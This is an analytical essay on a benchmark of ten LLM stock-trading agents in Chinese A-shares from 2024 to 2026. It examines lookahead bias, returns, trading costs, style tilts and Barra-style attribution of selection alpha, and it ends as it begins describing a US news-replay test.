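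*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a more direct test for memory. Researchers first ask a model to recall whether an outcome was up or down, then check whether its forecasts are more accurate in the cases it seems to remember. If they are, memory is probably helping. Zhu and colleagues could have run a similar test with the names shown. Comparing results before and after the training cutoff would have been less useful, since Step-3.5-Flash had only one clean window, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that researchers can't reliably distinguish memory from skill using a small sample from after the cutoff.

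### What the disguise takes away

Hiding a company's name also removes knowledge that an investor is entitled to use. In January 2024, someone who knew that Yangtze Power ran dams and Kweichow Moutai made expensive liquor could have reasoned that a weak economy would hurt liquor sales more than demand for electricity. The blinded agents could not reason this way, even though doing so requires no knowledge of the future.

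Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a disguised test is informative only if later knowledge can't affect the answers and the model shows some measurable skill. If it shows none, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the disguise may have removed something it needed. KTD-Fin's stock-picking results have this problem.

The runs with names and dates shown are weak evidence that knowing the companies did not make the models much better investors. If it had, the gap should have been larger than 1 point per window, especially as any memory of the period would have added to it. But Zhu and colleagues report only total returns and trading behaviour for these runs, without splitting the returns into market, style and selection alpha, so the models might have chosen companies better with the names shown and lost the benefit elsewhere.

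A model's knowledge of a company can also be a disadvantage. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) had GPT-3.5 judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company, then simulated trades based on its answers. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes this as the first systematic study of the memory problem in financial LLMs. For the period covered by the model's training, headlines with the names removed gave better results than the originals, especially for large companies. This is surprising, since the names would let the model draw on what it remembered. Glasserman and Lin concluded that GPT-3.5's general knowledge of a company distracted it from the headline's content. For later news, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

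A milder disguise could let a model use some of its legitimate knowledge. In Wang's benchmark, a blinded agent sees which of 11 sectors a company belongs to, but not its name. It can tell a bank from an oil producer, which is enough for some economic reasoning, although every extra detail also makes the company easier to recognise.

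## What the portfolios earned

With names and dates hidden, the ten agents' returns over the 27 months ranged from a loss of 24% to a gain of 85%. Their average return was 32.6%, a little below the index's.

| Model | Total return | Largest fall | Sharpe ratio | Yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.29% | 24.49% | 1.13 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.26% | 24.63% | 0.98 | 14 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.01% | 15.62% | 1.15 | 14 |
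| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.80% | 26.69% | 0.98 | 32 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.31% | 29.43% | 0.89 | 44 |
| CSI 300 | +36.92% | not given | not given | 0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.86% | 28.99% | 0.49 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.25% | 49.67% | 0.29 | 101 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.39% | 42.35% | 0.19 | 73 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.55% | 44.88% | 0.10 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.23% | 45.49% | −0.34 | 85 |

A portfolio's largest fall is its biggest drop in value from a peak to a later low. Gemini ended with a small profit, but at one point it had lost half its peak value. GPT-5.5 and Doubao earned almost the same return, but Doubao's largest fall was much smaller.

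The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average yearly return divided by its yearly volatility. A portfolio with an average return of 20% and a volatility of 20% has a ratio of 1. The usual version first subtracts the interest on a safe deposit from the return, but Zhu and colleagues set that interest to zero. They give no ratio for the CSI 300, but it would be about 0.9 if the index had a volatility of roughly 18%, a reasonable guess for this period. GPT-5.5 and Claude, at 0.98, were only slightly better, since most of their lead over the index came with higher volatility.

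### The market of 2024 to 2026

Chinese shares had been falling for three years when the simulated period began. In September 2024, average prices were still more than 30% below their level at the start of 2022, according to BOFIT's *Markets react positively to Chinese stimulus measures* (2024), a weekly review from a Bank of Finland research institute.

That month the Chinese authorities announced a large stimulus, including cheap funding for institutions to buy shares and for companies to buy back their own. The CSI 300 rose 16% in the week to 27 September. It was the market's biggest weekly rally since 2008, and the rush of orders caused delays at the Shanghai exchange, according to Bloomberg's *China's Biggest Stock Buying Frenzy in Years Overwhelms Exchange* (2024). The index closed up another 6% on 8 October, when trading resumed after a week's holiday (Fortune, 2024).

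The index rose 24.3% between 9 September and 15 November 2024, but only about 10% over the other 500 or so trading days combined. An agent that happened to hold cash during the rally would have missed most of the market's rise, and one that happened to hold the most volatile stocks could have gained a lead that lasted to the end.

The index rose 14.7% in 2024, with chip stocks up 53.9% and banks up 34.7%, according to RTÉ's *Chinese stocks post first annual gain since 2020, HK ends 4-year rout* (2024). It gained another 18% in 2025. Prices dipped that spring and then climbed, led by technology companies, and the ChiNext index of fast-growing companies rose 50%, according to BOFIT's *Brisk trading activity on Chinese stock exchanges last year* (2026).

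The market fell and then rebounded in the last weeks of the test. The CSI 300 lost 5.5% in March 2026 (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026) and closed at 4,440 on 3 April amid worries about the Middle East (RTHK, *Mainland stocks end in red for third straight week*, 2026). On 10 April it closed at 4,636.56, according to a Chinese broker's morning note (*晨会纪要*, 2026). ChiNext gained 9.5% in that final week (吴, *创业板指刷新逾四年新高*, 2026). If the test had ended a week earlier, the CSI 300's return would have been about 31% instead of 36.9%, and agents with a lot of technology stocks would probably have lost even more of their gains.

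These yearly price gains compound to roughly 35%, so the study's 36.9% return for the index seems to exclude dividends. If the simulator used dividend-adjusted prices, as backtests often do, the agents' returns included dividends that the index's return left out. Dividends of 2% to 3% a year would have raised the index's return to between about 42% and 45%, but the five agents that beat it would still have been ahead.

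### How the agents traded

The four agents with the lowest returns traded the most. Their yearly turnover was 73 to 101, compared with 14 to 44 for the five that beat the index. Because the figure counts purchases and sales separately, an agent with a turnover of 100 replaced its whole portfolio about 50 times a year, or roughly once a week. GPT-5.5 and Doubao replaced theirs about every seven weeks.

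Even those two traded more than the average investor in A-shares. *China A-share trading value crosses 400 trillion yuan mark in 2025* (Jiang, 2025) reports a turnover rate of about 1.74% for the whole market in 2025. The article calls this an annual rate, but it makes sense only as a daily one. At that rate, shares changed hands about four times in the year, or a little over eight if purchases and sales are counted separately.

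Trading costs were about 0.1% of the amount traded, so a turnover of 100 cost about 10% of the portfolio a year, or about 22 percentage points over the whole test. This is a rough estimate, and an agent that placed many small orders would have paid more because of the 5-yuan minimum.

Costs explain a large part of the bad results, but not all of them. With its costs added back, Gemini would have returned about 35%, close to the index. GLM would have returned about 20% and DeepSeek about 19%. Kimi would still have lost about 9% in a market that rose by more than a third.

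Frequent trading can be profitable. XGBoost, one of the trained factor models, had a turnover of 102 and returned 66% after costs, because its predictions earned more than the trades cost. The four LLMs spent about as much on trading, but their predictions earned much less. Light trading wasn't enough for success either, since Step-3.5-Flash traded less than Qwen or Claude and still fell behind the index.

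Step-3.5-Flash's stated reasons suggest why there was so much trading. It sold one holding because the stock showed the largest loss in the portfolio and was no longer among the 15 that had risen most over 20 days. That list changes all the time, so an agent that always holds the top stocks has to keep trading. LLMs also "trade too much" in Alpha Arena, a contest in US technology shares, according to a report quoted in FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich*.

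Two of the heaviest traders, Kimi and Gemini, also held the most concentrated portfolios. Kimi's was about as concentrated as one split equally among 11 stocks, and Gemini's as one split equally among 15. In portfolios this concentrated, one or two bad choices can lower returns a lot.

The agents also seemed far too confident, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether a stock would rise. Zhu and colleagues grouped the orders by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with how often the stocks went up. The typical gap was 25 percentage points for Claude, the smallest of the ten, and 43 points for Doubao, the largest. Doubao still had the third-highest return, so accurate confidence evidently wasn't what distinguished the agents with higher returns.

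### A taste for stocks that had just risen

Zhu and colleagues measured how strongly the portfolios leaned toward nine style factors. For each factor, they scored the 300 stocks so that the average stock scores 0 and a typical distance from the average (one standard deviation) is 1. A stock that scores +1 has more of the trait than about five in six of the others. The figures are averages for each group of models over the whole test.

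| Trait of the stocks held | LLM agents | Trained factor models |
|---|---|---|
| Rose during recent trading hours | +1.06 | −0.12 |
| Price near its high for the past year | +0.77 | +0.80 |
| Rose over the past year, leaving out the last month | +0.40 | +0.34 |
| Price and trading volume move together | +0.33 | −0.26 |
| Rose overnight | +0.28 | +0.12 |
| Volatile over the past 60 days | +0.23 | −0.66 |
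| Trading volume varies a lot | +0.11 | −0.60 |
| Prone to sharp falls rather than sharp rises | −0.08 | +0.42 |
| Hard to trade in large amounts | −0.32 | −0.34 |

Both groups tended to pick stocks that had done well over the past year and avoided those that were hard to trade. The LLMs' portfolios tilted most, by far, toward stocks that had recently gained between the market's open and close, and the trained models' portfolios tilted slightly away from such stocks. The LLMs also leaned toward volatile stocks, while the trained models leaned away from them about three times as strongly.

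The LLMs bought stocks that were moving sharply, while the trained models bought stocks that had been rising steadily. The LLMs chose this style themselves. Their screening tool ranked stocks by whatever measure they specified, and their instructions did not tell them to prefer stocks that had recently risen.

Both volatile and steady stocks did well in this period. Shares in chip and technology companies, which tend to swing a lot, had two excellent years. Bank shares, usually among the steadiest, also did much better than the index in 2024, although they lagged in the most frantic part of the rally. Bloomberg reported that bank shares fell on 27 September 2024, when 266 of the 300 stocks in the index rose. The test did not include a long slump in technology shares, which might have made the LLMs' average return much worse.

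### The trained factor models

Fourteen of the eighteen trained factor models beat the CSI 300. The best, a neural network called SFM, returned 86.58%, slightly more than Qwen, and its largest fall was 7.41%, compared with Qwen's 24.49%.

| | Ten LLM agents | Eighteen trained factor models |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the index | 5 | 14 |
| Best return | +85.29% | +86.58% |
| Median return | +39.1% | +55.3% |
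| Worst return | −24.23% | +22.67% |
| Range of largest falls | 15.62% to 49.67% | 7.41% to 21.75% |

The lowest-earning of the eighteen trained models still earned more than each of the five LLMs that trailed the index. All eighteen also had smaller maximum falls than nine of the ten LLMs, as one would expect from portfolios of less volatile stocks.

These methods are old and cheap by 2026 standards. Their training data ended before the test period, so memory can't explain their results. But unlike the LLMs, they had years of Chinese prices to learn from. They also had a sensible fixed rule for turning rankings into trades, and some of the LLMs might have done much better with the same rule.

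Klement's title, *AI cannot pick stocks*, is therefore too broad even for the study it summarises. A neural network trained on share prices is AI by any ordinary definition, and quantitative funds have used statistical models to choose stocks for decades. The study's evidence is about LLMs that trade from price tables and cannot write code or test a rule on past data.

The results don't show that trained models can pick stocks, either. Zhu and colleagues published the split into market, style and selection alpha only for the LLMs, so we can't tell how much of SFM's 86.58% came from its choice of companies. The fourteen successes out of eighteen are also weaker evidence than fourteen independent successes would be, because fifteen of the eighteen models leaned the same way on all nine style factors and so largely made the same bet. If steady stocks with rising prices happened to do well, most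 of the models would have beaten the index together.

### Luck and the length of the record

Even a lead as large as Qwen's 48 points over the index could be luck if it varied a lot along the way. Investors account for this variation with the information ratio, the average yearly lead divided by the volatility of that lead. If a fund beats its index by 5 points a year on average, and the lead typically varies by 10 points from year to year, its information ratio is 0.5.

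A longer record makes skill easier to see, because a steady lead grows in proportion to the number of years, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. After four years, the fund in this example should be about 20 points ahead, but the typical effect of luck is also 20 points in either direction. After sixteen years, the fund should be 80 points ahead, and the typical effect of luck is only 40 points. Multiplying the information ratio by the square root of the years gives an approximate t-statistic, which is the result divided by the typical effect of luck. By convention, researchers start to take a result seriously when the t-statistic reaches about 2 or -2.

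The test lasted 548 trading days, or about 2.17 years at 252 days a year. Multiplying a portfolio's published information ratio by the square root of 2.17 gives a rough t-statistic. Qwen's ratio of 0.48 gives about 0.7, Kimi's −0.77 gives about −1.1, and SFM's 0.57 gives about 0.8. Zhu and colleagues don't report these t-statistics, but all three are well below 2 in size, the usual threshold for statistical significance. On these figures, luck could explain both the best and the worst results among the ten LLMs.

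The published information ratios may be too low, however. Qwen's return and Sharpe ratio imply that its portfolio had a volatility of about 29% a year and led the index by an average of about 16 points a year. With an information ratio of 0.48, the volatility of that lead would have to be about 33%, higher than the portfolio's own. This is very odd for a portfolio of stocks from the index, because the two should have risen and fallen together on most days, and subtracting the index's return cancels out those shared movements. The figures for GPT-5.5, Claude and SFM have the same problem. Perhaps the calculation compared each day's portfolio return with the index's return on a different day.

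If the portfolios followed the index about as closely as one would expect (a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8, again assuming an index volatility of 18%), Qwen's t-statistic would be about 1.2 to 1.3 and Kimi's about −1.9 to −2.3. Qwen's lead could still easily be luck. Kimi's result would be at or slightly beyond the threshold for statistical significance, which is plausible because trading costs, which were not a matter of luck, set it back by more than 8% a year on their own.

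Qwen's lead is also weaker evidence of skill because Qwen was singled out as the best of ten after the test, not chosen before it began. If ten traders without any skill made independent bets, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one would reach a t-statistic of 2.

An information ratio of 0.5 is good for a professional fund manager. A model with a true ratio of 0.5 would need about 16 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, and would still have only an even chance of exceeding 2. No LLM stays in use nearly that long. For a clearer answer, researchers need either many more separate bets, for instance in other markets and periods, or a way to remove the large swings in returns caused by the market and investment styles, so that any skill at choosing companies is easier to see.

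## How much of the return came from choosing stocks

The market and the type of stock an agent holds cause most of the swings in its account, and these swings can hide what it gained or lost by choosing particular companies. Zhu and colleagues therefore used attribution to measure that gain or loss separately. They argue that a benchmark based only on returns overrates agents that happen to hold a winning type of stock. They call the return left after attribution a "closer proxy" for the ability to select stocks. Klement goes further and treats it as stock-picking alpha.

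### Splitting up one day's return

For each trading day, Zhu and colleagues fitted one formula to the returns of all the CSI 300 stocks that an agent could have bought:

rᵢ = f₀ + xᵢ₁λ₁ + xᵢ₂λ₂ + … + xᵢ₉λ₉ + εᵢ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| rᵢ | The return of stock i from the previous day's close to this day's close |
| f₀ | The common return, which is the same for every stock |
| xᵢ₁ to xᵢ₉ | The stock's exposures to the nine style factors, based on earlier data only |
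| λ₁ to λ₉ | The style returns, meaning what one unit of exposure to each factor earned that day |
| εᵢ | The residual, meaning the part of the stock's return that the other terms don't explain |

The exposures are the same standardised scores used to compare the agents' styles. The researchers capped extreme scores to keep a few outliers from distorting the result.

The returns and exposures are known, so only the common return and the nine style returns are unknown. A weighted least-squares regression finds the ten values that minimize the sum of the squared residuals, with some stocks counting more than others. Zhu and colleagues don't say how they weighted the stocks. In *The Barra US Equity Model (USE4) Methodology Notes*, Menchero, Orr and Wang (2011) weight each stock by the square root of the company's market value, because the residuals of large companies vary less.

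In this kind of regression, the stocks' residuals average zero each day when weighted by the regression's own weights. An agent that picked at random among stocks of its preferred style should therefore have a selection alpha of about zero before costs. A large negative alpha means the agent did worse than random picking.

To get from stocks to a portfolio, the researchers multiplied each stock's terms by the stock's share of the portfolio, wᵢ, and added them up:

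R = f₀ + X₁λ₁ + X₂λ₂ + … + X₉λ₉ + α

R is the portfolio's return. X₁ is the average exposure of its holdings to the first factor, weighted by holding size, and X₂ to X₉ are the same averages for the other factors. The last term, α = w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + …, is the selection alpha. Menchero and colleagues use the same arithmetic for Barra's US model.

Suppose an agent holds only stocks A and B, and the formula has one factor, recent price rise. One day, the regression across all 300 stocks gives a common return of 0.5% and a style return of 0.4% per unit of exposure.

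| | Stock A | Stock B | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of portfolio | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Exposure to recent price rise | +2.0 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Actual return | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.96% |
| Common return | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.50% |
| Style (exposure × 0.4%) | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.56% |
| Residual | −0.3% | +0.2% | −0.10% |

Stock A rose more than stock B, but it was the worse choice. It gained only 1.0%, while a stock whose price had recently risen that steeply would be expected to gain 1.3% on a day like this. The agent made 9,600 yuan on a portfolio of 1,000,000 yuan. The common return contributed 5,000 yuan and style 5,600 yuan, while the choice of stocks lost 1,000 yuan.

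The published formula gives every agent the whole common return, which can't be right for an agent that holds cash. An agent with a fifth of its portfolio in cash can earn the common return on only the other four fifths. The reported common return differs for each agent, so the researchers presumably scaled it by the share of the portfolio in stocks.

### The results for the ten agents

Zhu and colleagues added up each part over the whole test, then averaged the totals across each model's runs. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

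| Model | Total | Selection alpha | Style | Common return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8 | +0.2 | +16.6 | +35.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3 | −0.7 | +29.2 | +41.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +53.3 | −4.7 | +15.5 | +42.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +48.6 | −7.4 | +26.4 | +29.6 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +33.3 | −13.7 | +17.5 | +29.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9 | −14.9 | +11.8 | +40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +23.4 | −38.5 | +23.6 | +38.3 |
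| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +18.6 | −43.0 | +23.1 | +38.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | +5.1 | −61.9 | +27.5 | +39.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | +22.0 | +32.1 |

Every agent earned a lot from the market and from style. GLM earned 67 points from the two together, more than any agent except Qwen, but lost almost all of it in stock selection. The CSI 300's daily returns, added up in the same way, come to about 35 points, so all ten agents would have beaten the index if their selection alpha had been zero.

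Part of that lead required no decision about style. The common return is roughly the return of a typical stock in the index, and Doubao's 42.5 points of common return already exceeded the index's return. The index gives most weight to the largest companies, so it trails the typical stock when smaller companies do better. Dividends may also have added to the stocks' returns but not to the index's. The Barra US model avoids most of this problem by scaling its exposures so that its common return closely follows the market.

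The models' common returns probably differ mostly because they held different amounts of cash. Step-3.5-Flash's common return was about 70% of Doubao's, which would fit a portfolio with almost a third of its money in cash. Holding cash cost a lot in a rising market, but it doesn't affect selection alpha.

The agents' total returns differ mainly because of selection. Selection alpha varies by 78 points between agents, compared with 17 for style and 13 for the common return. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the four weakest agents chose the same types of stock as the others but did much worse within those types.

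The ranking by selection alpha is quite similar to the ranking by return, although the authors write that it "diverges sharply." Claude rises from fourth by return to first by selection alpha, and GPT-5.5 falls from second to sixth. No other model moves more than one place, and the bottom four stay in the same order. The rankings are similar because selection varied much more across agents than the other parts of the return did.

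Even GPT-5.5's fall has little to do with attribution. Its return in the main ranking was 61.26%, but its total in the attribution table is only 36.9 points, partly because the attribution adds up daily returns without compounding them. Two gains of 10% add up to 20 points but compound to 21%, while a loss of 10% and a gain of 10% add up to zero but compound to a loss of 1%. GPT-5.5's return and Sharpe ratio imply that the daily returns behind the 61.26% added up to about 55 points, so the lack of compounding explains only about 6 of the 24 points between the two figures.

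The rest of the gap probably comes from large differences between GPT-5.5's runs. The main ranking uses the median run, while the attribution uses the average. If there were three runs and the middle one earned about 55 points, the worst must have earned less than 1 point for the average to be 36.9. With compounding, that run probably lost money, while another run with the same instructions and market data probably made more than 60%.

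GPT-5.5 ranks fifth by the totals in the attribution table and sixth after the market and style effects are removed. Its drop from second by return to sixth by selection therefore comes mostly from comparing a median with an average.

### How the method differs from Barra's

Zhu and colleagues call their method "Barra-style". This is more accurate than Klement's description of it as the usual Barra method, because the method uses Barra's arithmetic with a very different set of factors. MSCI, the investment-data company that now owns the Barra name, developed a model for Chinese shares called CNE5, which has ten style factors and 32 industry factors. MSCI's *Barra China Equity Model (CNE5) Descriptor Details* (2013) defines the style factors.

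| What the factors cover | KTD-Fin | Barra's CNE5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term price rise | Past year without the last month; closeness to the past year's high | Past two years without the last month, with recent months counting more |
| Volatility | Past 60 days | Mainly the past year |
| Trading | How hard the stock is to trade; variation in the amount traded; whether price and volume move together | Share of the company's stock that changes hands |
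| Recent overnight and daytime moves | One factor each | None |
| Lopsided returns | Sharp falls compared with sharp rises | None |
| Sensitivity to the market | None | Beta |
| Company size | None | Two factors |
| Valuation | None | Book value and earnings, each compared with price |
| Growth and debt | None | One factor each |
| Industry | None | 32 factors |

All nine of KTD-Fin's factors come from prices and trading volumes. The two sets of factors overlap somewhat more than the table suggests, because small companies' shares are often harder to trade and volatile stocks often react strongly to the market. But none of KTD-Fin's factors shows whether a company's shares are cheap, whether it is heavily in debt or whether it is a bank.

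Menchero and colleagues call leaving out important factors "a common pitfall". KTD-Fin counts the effect of any missing factor as selection alpha unless one of its nine factors captures it. Bank shares, for example, rose 34.7% in 2024. If stocks with similar price histories rose less, an agent that held six banks would get credit for six good choices, although it had made one bet on an industry. The agents couldn't see which stocks were banks, but stocks in the same industry tend to rise together, so a list of the biggest recent risers can easily be full of companies from one industry.

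Stubbs and Jeet (2016), in *Adjusted Factor-Based Performance Attribution*, show that leaving out one factor can make a loss from stock selection look like a gain. They work for Axioma, which sells its own risk models. They simulated a portfolio of large US companies from 1995 to 2013, favouring those with high growth. It beat its index by about 1.5 percentage points a year. When they analysed the return using ten sectors and four styles, but not growth, the portfolio appeared to gain 1.65 points a year from selection. The t-statistic was 2.67, which would normally count as good evidence of skill. When they added growth as a factor, selection became a loss of 0.88 points a year.

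The loss from stock selection was misleading too. Stubbs and Jeet found that the second analysis overstated how much the portfolio leaned toward growth and value. It therefore credited too much of the return to style, and the remainder, which it counted as selection, had to be negative for the parts to add up to the total return. After they corrected for this, selection was almost exactly zero, as expected for a portfolio built by a simple rule. Before the correction, the style and selection parts tended to move in opposite directions in all twelve portfolios they tested with growth included.

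KTD-Fin's results have a similar pattern, with large gains from style and losses from selection for nine of the ten agents. If the analysis overstated the agents' exposures, some of the losses aren't real. The correction for growth in the US example was 39%. Cutting Qwen's style return by 39% would move about 11 points into its selection alpha, making that alpha clearly positive. But there is no particular reason to think KTD-Fin has an error this large, or any error at all. Zhu and colleagues could check by testing whether the daily style and selection returns move in opposite directions.

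The missing beta factor may instead have raised the LLMs' selection alpha. Beta measures how strongly a stock reacts to the market. A stock with a beta of 1.2 tends to gain 12% when the market gains 10%, but KTD-Fin's common return is the same for every stock. Menchero and colleagues warn against treating this kind of return as a full measure of market exposure. The LLMs leaned toward volatile stocks, which usually have high betas. In a rising market, any extra gain that the volatility factor missed would have counted toward their selection alpha.

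KTD-Fin's factors also have an advantage over Barra's because they cover recent overnight and daytime price moves. Barra's momentum factor leaves out the last month, and CNE5 has no factor for those moves. The LLM agents' strongest tilt was toward stocks that had recently risen during trading hours, so with Barra's factors, much of the gain or loss from that tilt would have counted as selection. Barra prefers traits that change slowly, but a trader that replaces its portfolio every week needs factors that change faster. Menchero and colleagues consider a factor too unstable if the correlation between stocks' exposures in one month and the next is below 0.80.

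To avoid choosing factors that would produce a particular result, the researchers selected the nine using data from before the test. They also left out factors that largely repeated the others, measuring the overlap with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one factor's variation that the other factors explain. If the others explain 80% of it, the variance inflation factor is 5. Leaving out overlapping factors makes it easier to separate the effects of the nine, but it doesn't show whether another relevant factor is missing.

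### Skill that counts as style

The agents had only prices and trading volumes, and the attribution removes the effects of nine traits also based on prices and volumes. This leaves little room for selection alpha. For example, an agent might discover from the data that stocks near their yearly high keep rising if they are not too volatile. That would be useful, but the attribution would count nearly all of the profit as style.

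An agent could still earn selection alpha from patterns the formula misses. In the formula, each additional unit of a trait has the same effect, so it can't describe a trait that helps up to a point and then hurts. It also can't describe traits that matter only in combination. But an LLM that can't run programs is unlikely to find many such patterns by reading tables of figures. Selection alpha is much better suited to agents that also read company accounts or news, because those could contain information about a company that its past prices don't.

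The ten agents earned an average of 21 points from style, or about 10 points a year. Some of this could reflect skill, but all ten gained from style, including Kimi, which lost money overall. The simplest explanation is that LLMs tend to pick stocks that have recently risen, and that such stocks did well in this period.

One could test whether an agent was skilled at choosing styles by comparing its style return with what it would have earned by keeping its average exposures throughout. An agent that leaned toward volatile stocks just before they rose, and away from them before they fell, would earn more than it would have with constant exposures. Zhu and colleagues calculated the exposures for every day but published only averages for the two groups of models, so Klement's description of the exposures as accidental remains untested.

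The study did not publish the selection alpha of the eighteen trained factor models, which would have been a useful comparison because these models rank stocks by the same nine factors. The linear model adds up the nine factors with fixed weights, so almost all of its return, apart from luck and costs, should count as style. If SFM, the most profitable of the eighteen, also had a selection alpha near zero, Qwen's −0.7 would be a normal result for any method that uses only prices. An SFM alpha of +20 would show that the price data contained something the LLMs had missed.

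### Trading costs

Zhu and colleagues don't say where trading costs appear in the attribution. Their formula for selection alpha includes only the stocks' residuals, so it should exclude costs. But the published totals seem to be returns after costs. If so, selection alpha must include the costs, because the three parts always add up to the total and the other two, the common return and the style returns, come from the stocks' prices. This is an inference from the published figures, and the researchers may have handled costs differently.

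The inference comes from comparing the totals in the attribution table with the returns in the main ranking. Multiplying a portfolio's Sharpe ratio by its volatility gives its average yearly return, and multiplying that by the 2.17 years of the test gives the sum of its daily returns. Qwen's Sharpe ratio of 1.13 and volatility of about 29% give roughly 71 points after costs, or about 78 before trading costs of about 7 points. The published total is 70.3, which is closer to the figure after costs.

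Gemini is a better test because it traded much more. Its Sharpe ratio of 0.29 and volatility of about 40% imply a return of about 25 points after costs or 47 before, and the published total is 23.4. The totals for DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi are also much closer to their returns after costs than before. Step-3.5-Flash's total is slightly closer to its return before costs, and GPT-5.5's is far below both. Differences between runs could explain these two exceptions, and the heavy traders are better evidence because their large costs put the two returns further apart.

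The next table adds trading costs back, again assuming they were about 0.1% of the amount traded. The figures are rough, partly because turnover comes from each model's median run, while selection alpha is the average across its runs.

| Model | Published selection alpha | Estimated costs | Selection alpha before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.2 | 6.9 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −0.7 | 6.9 | +6.2 |
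| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | −4.7 | 3.1 | −1.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | −7.4 | 9.5 | +2.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | −13.7 | 5.4 | −8.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | −14.9 | 3.1 | −11.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −38.5 | 22.0 | −16.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −43.0 | 16.0 | −27.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −61.9 | 21.8 | −40.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −77.8 | 18.5 | −59.3 |

Three agents have a positive selection alpha before costs, and only one does after costs. Costs account for more than half of Gemini's apparent losses from selection and about a quarter of Kimi's.

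Investors pay these costs, so the published figures are the right ones for deciding whether to give an agent money. They are less useful for judging whether it can tell good stocks from bad, because a rule limiting trades could cut the costs without improving its choice of stocks.

Buying at the opening price may also have affected selection alpha. Suppose an agent decides on Monday night to buy a stock, which then opens 1% higher on Tuesday. The agent pays the higher price and misses that gain, but the formula uses the stock's whole return from Monday's close to Tuesday's close. If the calculation already includes the stock in Tuesday's portfolio, it counts the missed 1% as a loss from stock selection. This would lower the selection alpha of agents that buy rising stocks and replace their portfolios every week. If their purchases opened 0.2% higher on average, 50 replacements a year would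 lower it by 10 percentage points.

*Performance Attribution* (2019), a review from the CFA Institute's research foundation, distinguishes methods that use only a portfolio's holdings from methods that also use its trades. Holdings-based methods are cheaper and easier, but including trades is more accurate and matches the return the client receives. The review cites research by Spaulding showing that holdings-based methods can leave a large unexplained remainder. Zhu and colleagues have a complete record of every simulated trade, so they could separate the effects of costs and opening prices from the effect of stock choice.

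### How much could be luck

Zhu and colleagues describe the selection alpha of nine agents as "measurably negative", but they publish neither the range between runs nor standard errors, which would show how much of it could be luck. Wang tested US agents with a simpler four-factor method, reported standard errors, and found no significant alpha in any of 91 runs.

A portfolio's residual volatility can be roughly estimated from how concentrated it was. Kimi's portfolio was about as concentrated as one with 11 equal holdings. If the residual of a typical stock has a volatility of 30% a year, which is plausible for a large Chinese company, and the residuals are independent, the portfolio's figure is 30% divided by the square root of 11. That is about 9% a year, or about 13 points over the whole test. But the residuals aren't independent, because companies in the same industry move together and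 KTD-Fin has no industry factors, so it seems safer to double the figure to about 27 points.

Kimi's selection alpha before costs, −59 points, is still more than twice the typical effect of luck in size. The ratio is about 2.5 for GLM and 1.9 for DeepSeek. For the other seven agents, selection alpha before costs is no larger than luck would typically produce. These include Gemini, whose published alpha Klement calls catastrophic, and Claude and Qwen, whose small gains from selection are therefore not evidence of skill.

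A selection alpha near zero is also weaker evidence of a lack of skill when an agent owns most of the available stocks. Such an agent has hardly chosen between them, so its selection alpha should be close to zero whether or not it has any skill. Qwen's portfolio was about as spread out as 200 equal holdings and Doubao's as 250, out of 300 stocks in the index. The rest of their results came mainly from how much of each type of stock they held. Claude's portfolio was more selective, about as concentrated as 80 equal holdings.

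The study's main conclusion holds up fairly well. The successful agents earned most of their money from the market and from style, and adding back costs doesn't change that. Before costs, selection contributed about 6 of Qwen's 77 points and 7 of Claude's 59. A better set of factors could change these figures, but nothing in the published results suggests that any of the ten agents was a good stock picker. The count of nine failures out of ten and the order of the six agents with the highest selection alpha are much less reliable. The count depends on how one treats costs.

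The very large losses of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek are harder to explain. In a market where prices already reflect most information, consistently choosing bad stocks should be almost as hard as consistently choosing good ones. Before costs, Kimi's choices did about 27 points a year worse than random choices of the same style. If its judgment caused that gap, investors could improve their returns by avoiding the stocks it bought.

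Much of these losses might come from a single habit, buying the stocks that have just risen most. Such stocks often fall back, so an agent that keeps buying them would lose money repeatedly. Because the researchers limited extreme exposures, the style factors would only partly capture the resulting losses, and the rest would count as bad selection. Telling the agent not to buy after a sharp jump might therefore help it more than a better understanding of companies. Measurement problems, such as the treatment of opening prices, could also have made the losses look larger than they were.

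## Replays of past markets with news and longer histories

The KTD-Fin agents had only prices and trading volumes, so their results don't show whether LLMs can pick stocks when they can read about the companies. News ought to suit LLMs better than tables of figures, since they learn mostly from text. Wang tested this in November 2026 by replaying three periods of the US stock market with the headlines of the time.

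### A replay with headlines

Wang gave each agent $100,000 and a list of 56 large US companies. The agents made their decisions after the close of every fifth trading day, and their orders went through at the next day's opening price. Each agent could hold up to ten stocks and earned interest on its cash. Each trade cost at least 0.05% of the amount traded (5 basis points).

For each stock, the agent received recent returns, technical measures and up to three headlines from the past 72 hours. It also got a news score, which a program calculated from positive and negative words in the headlines. The agent had no company financial statements or research tools. It received everything in one message and replied with its orders.

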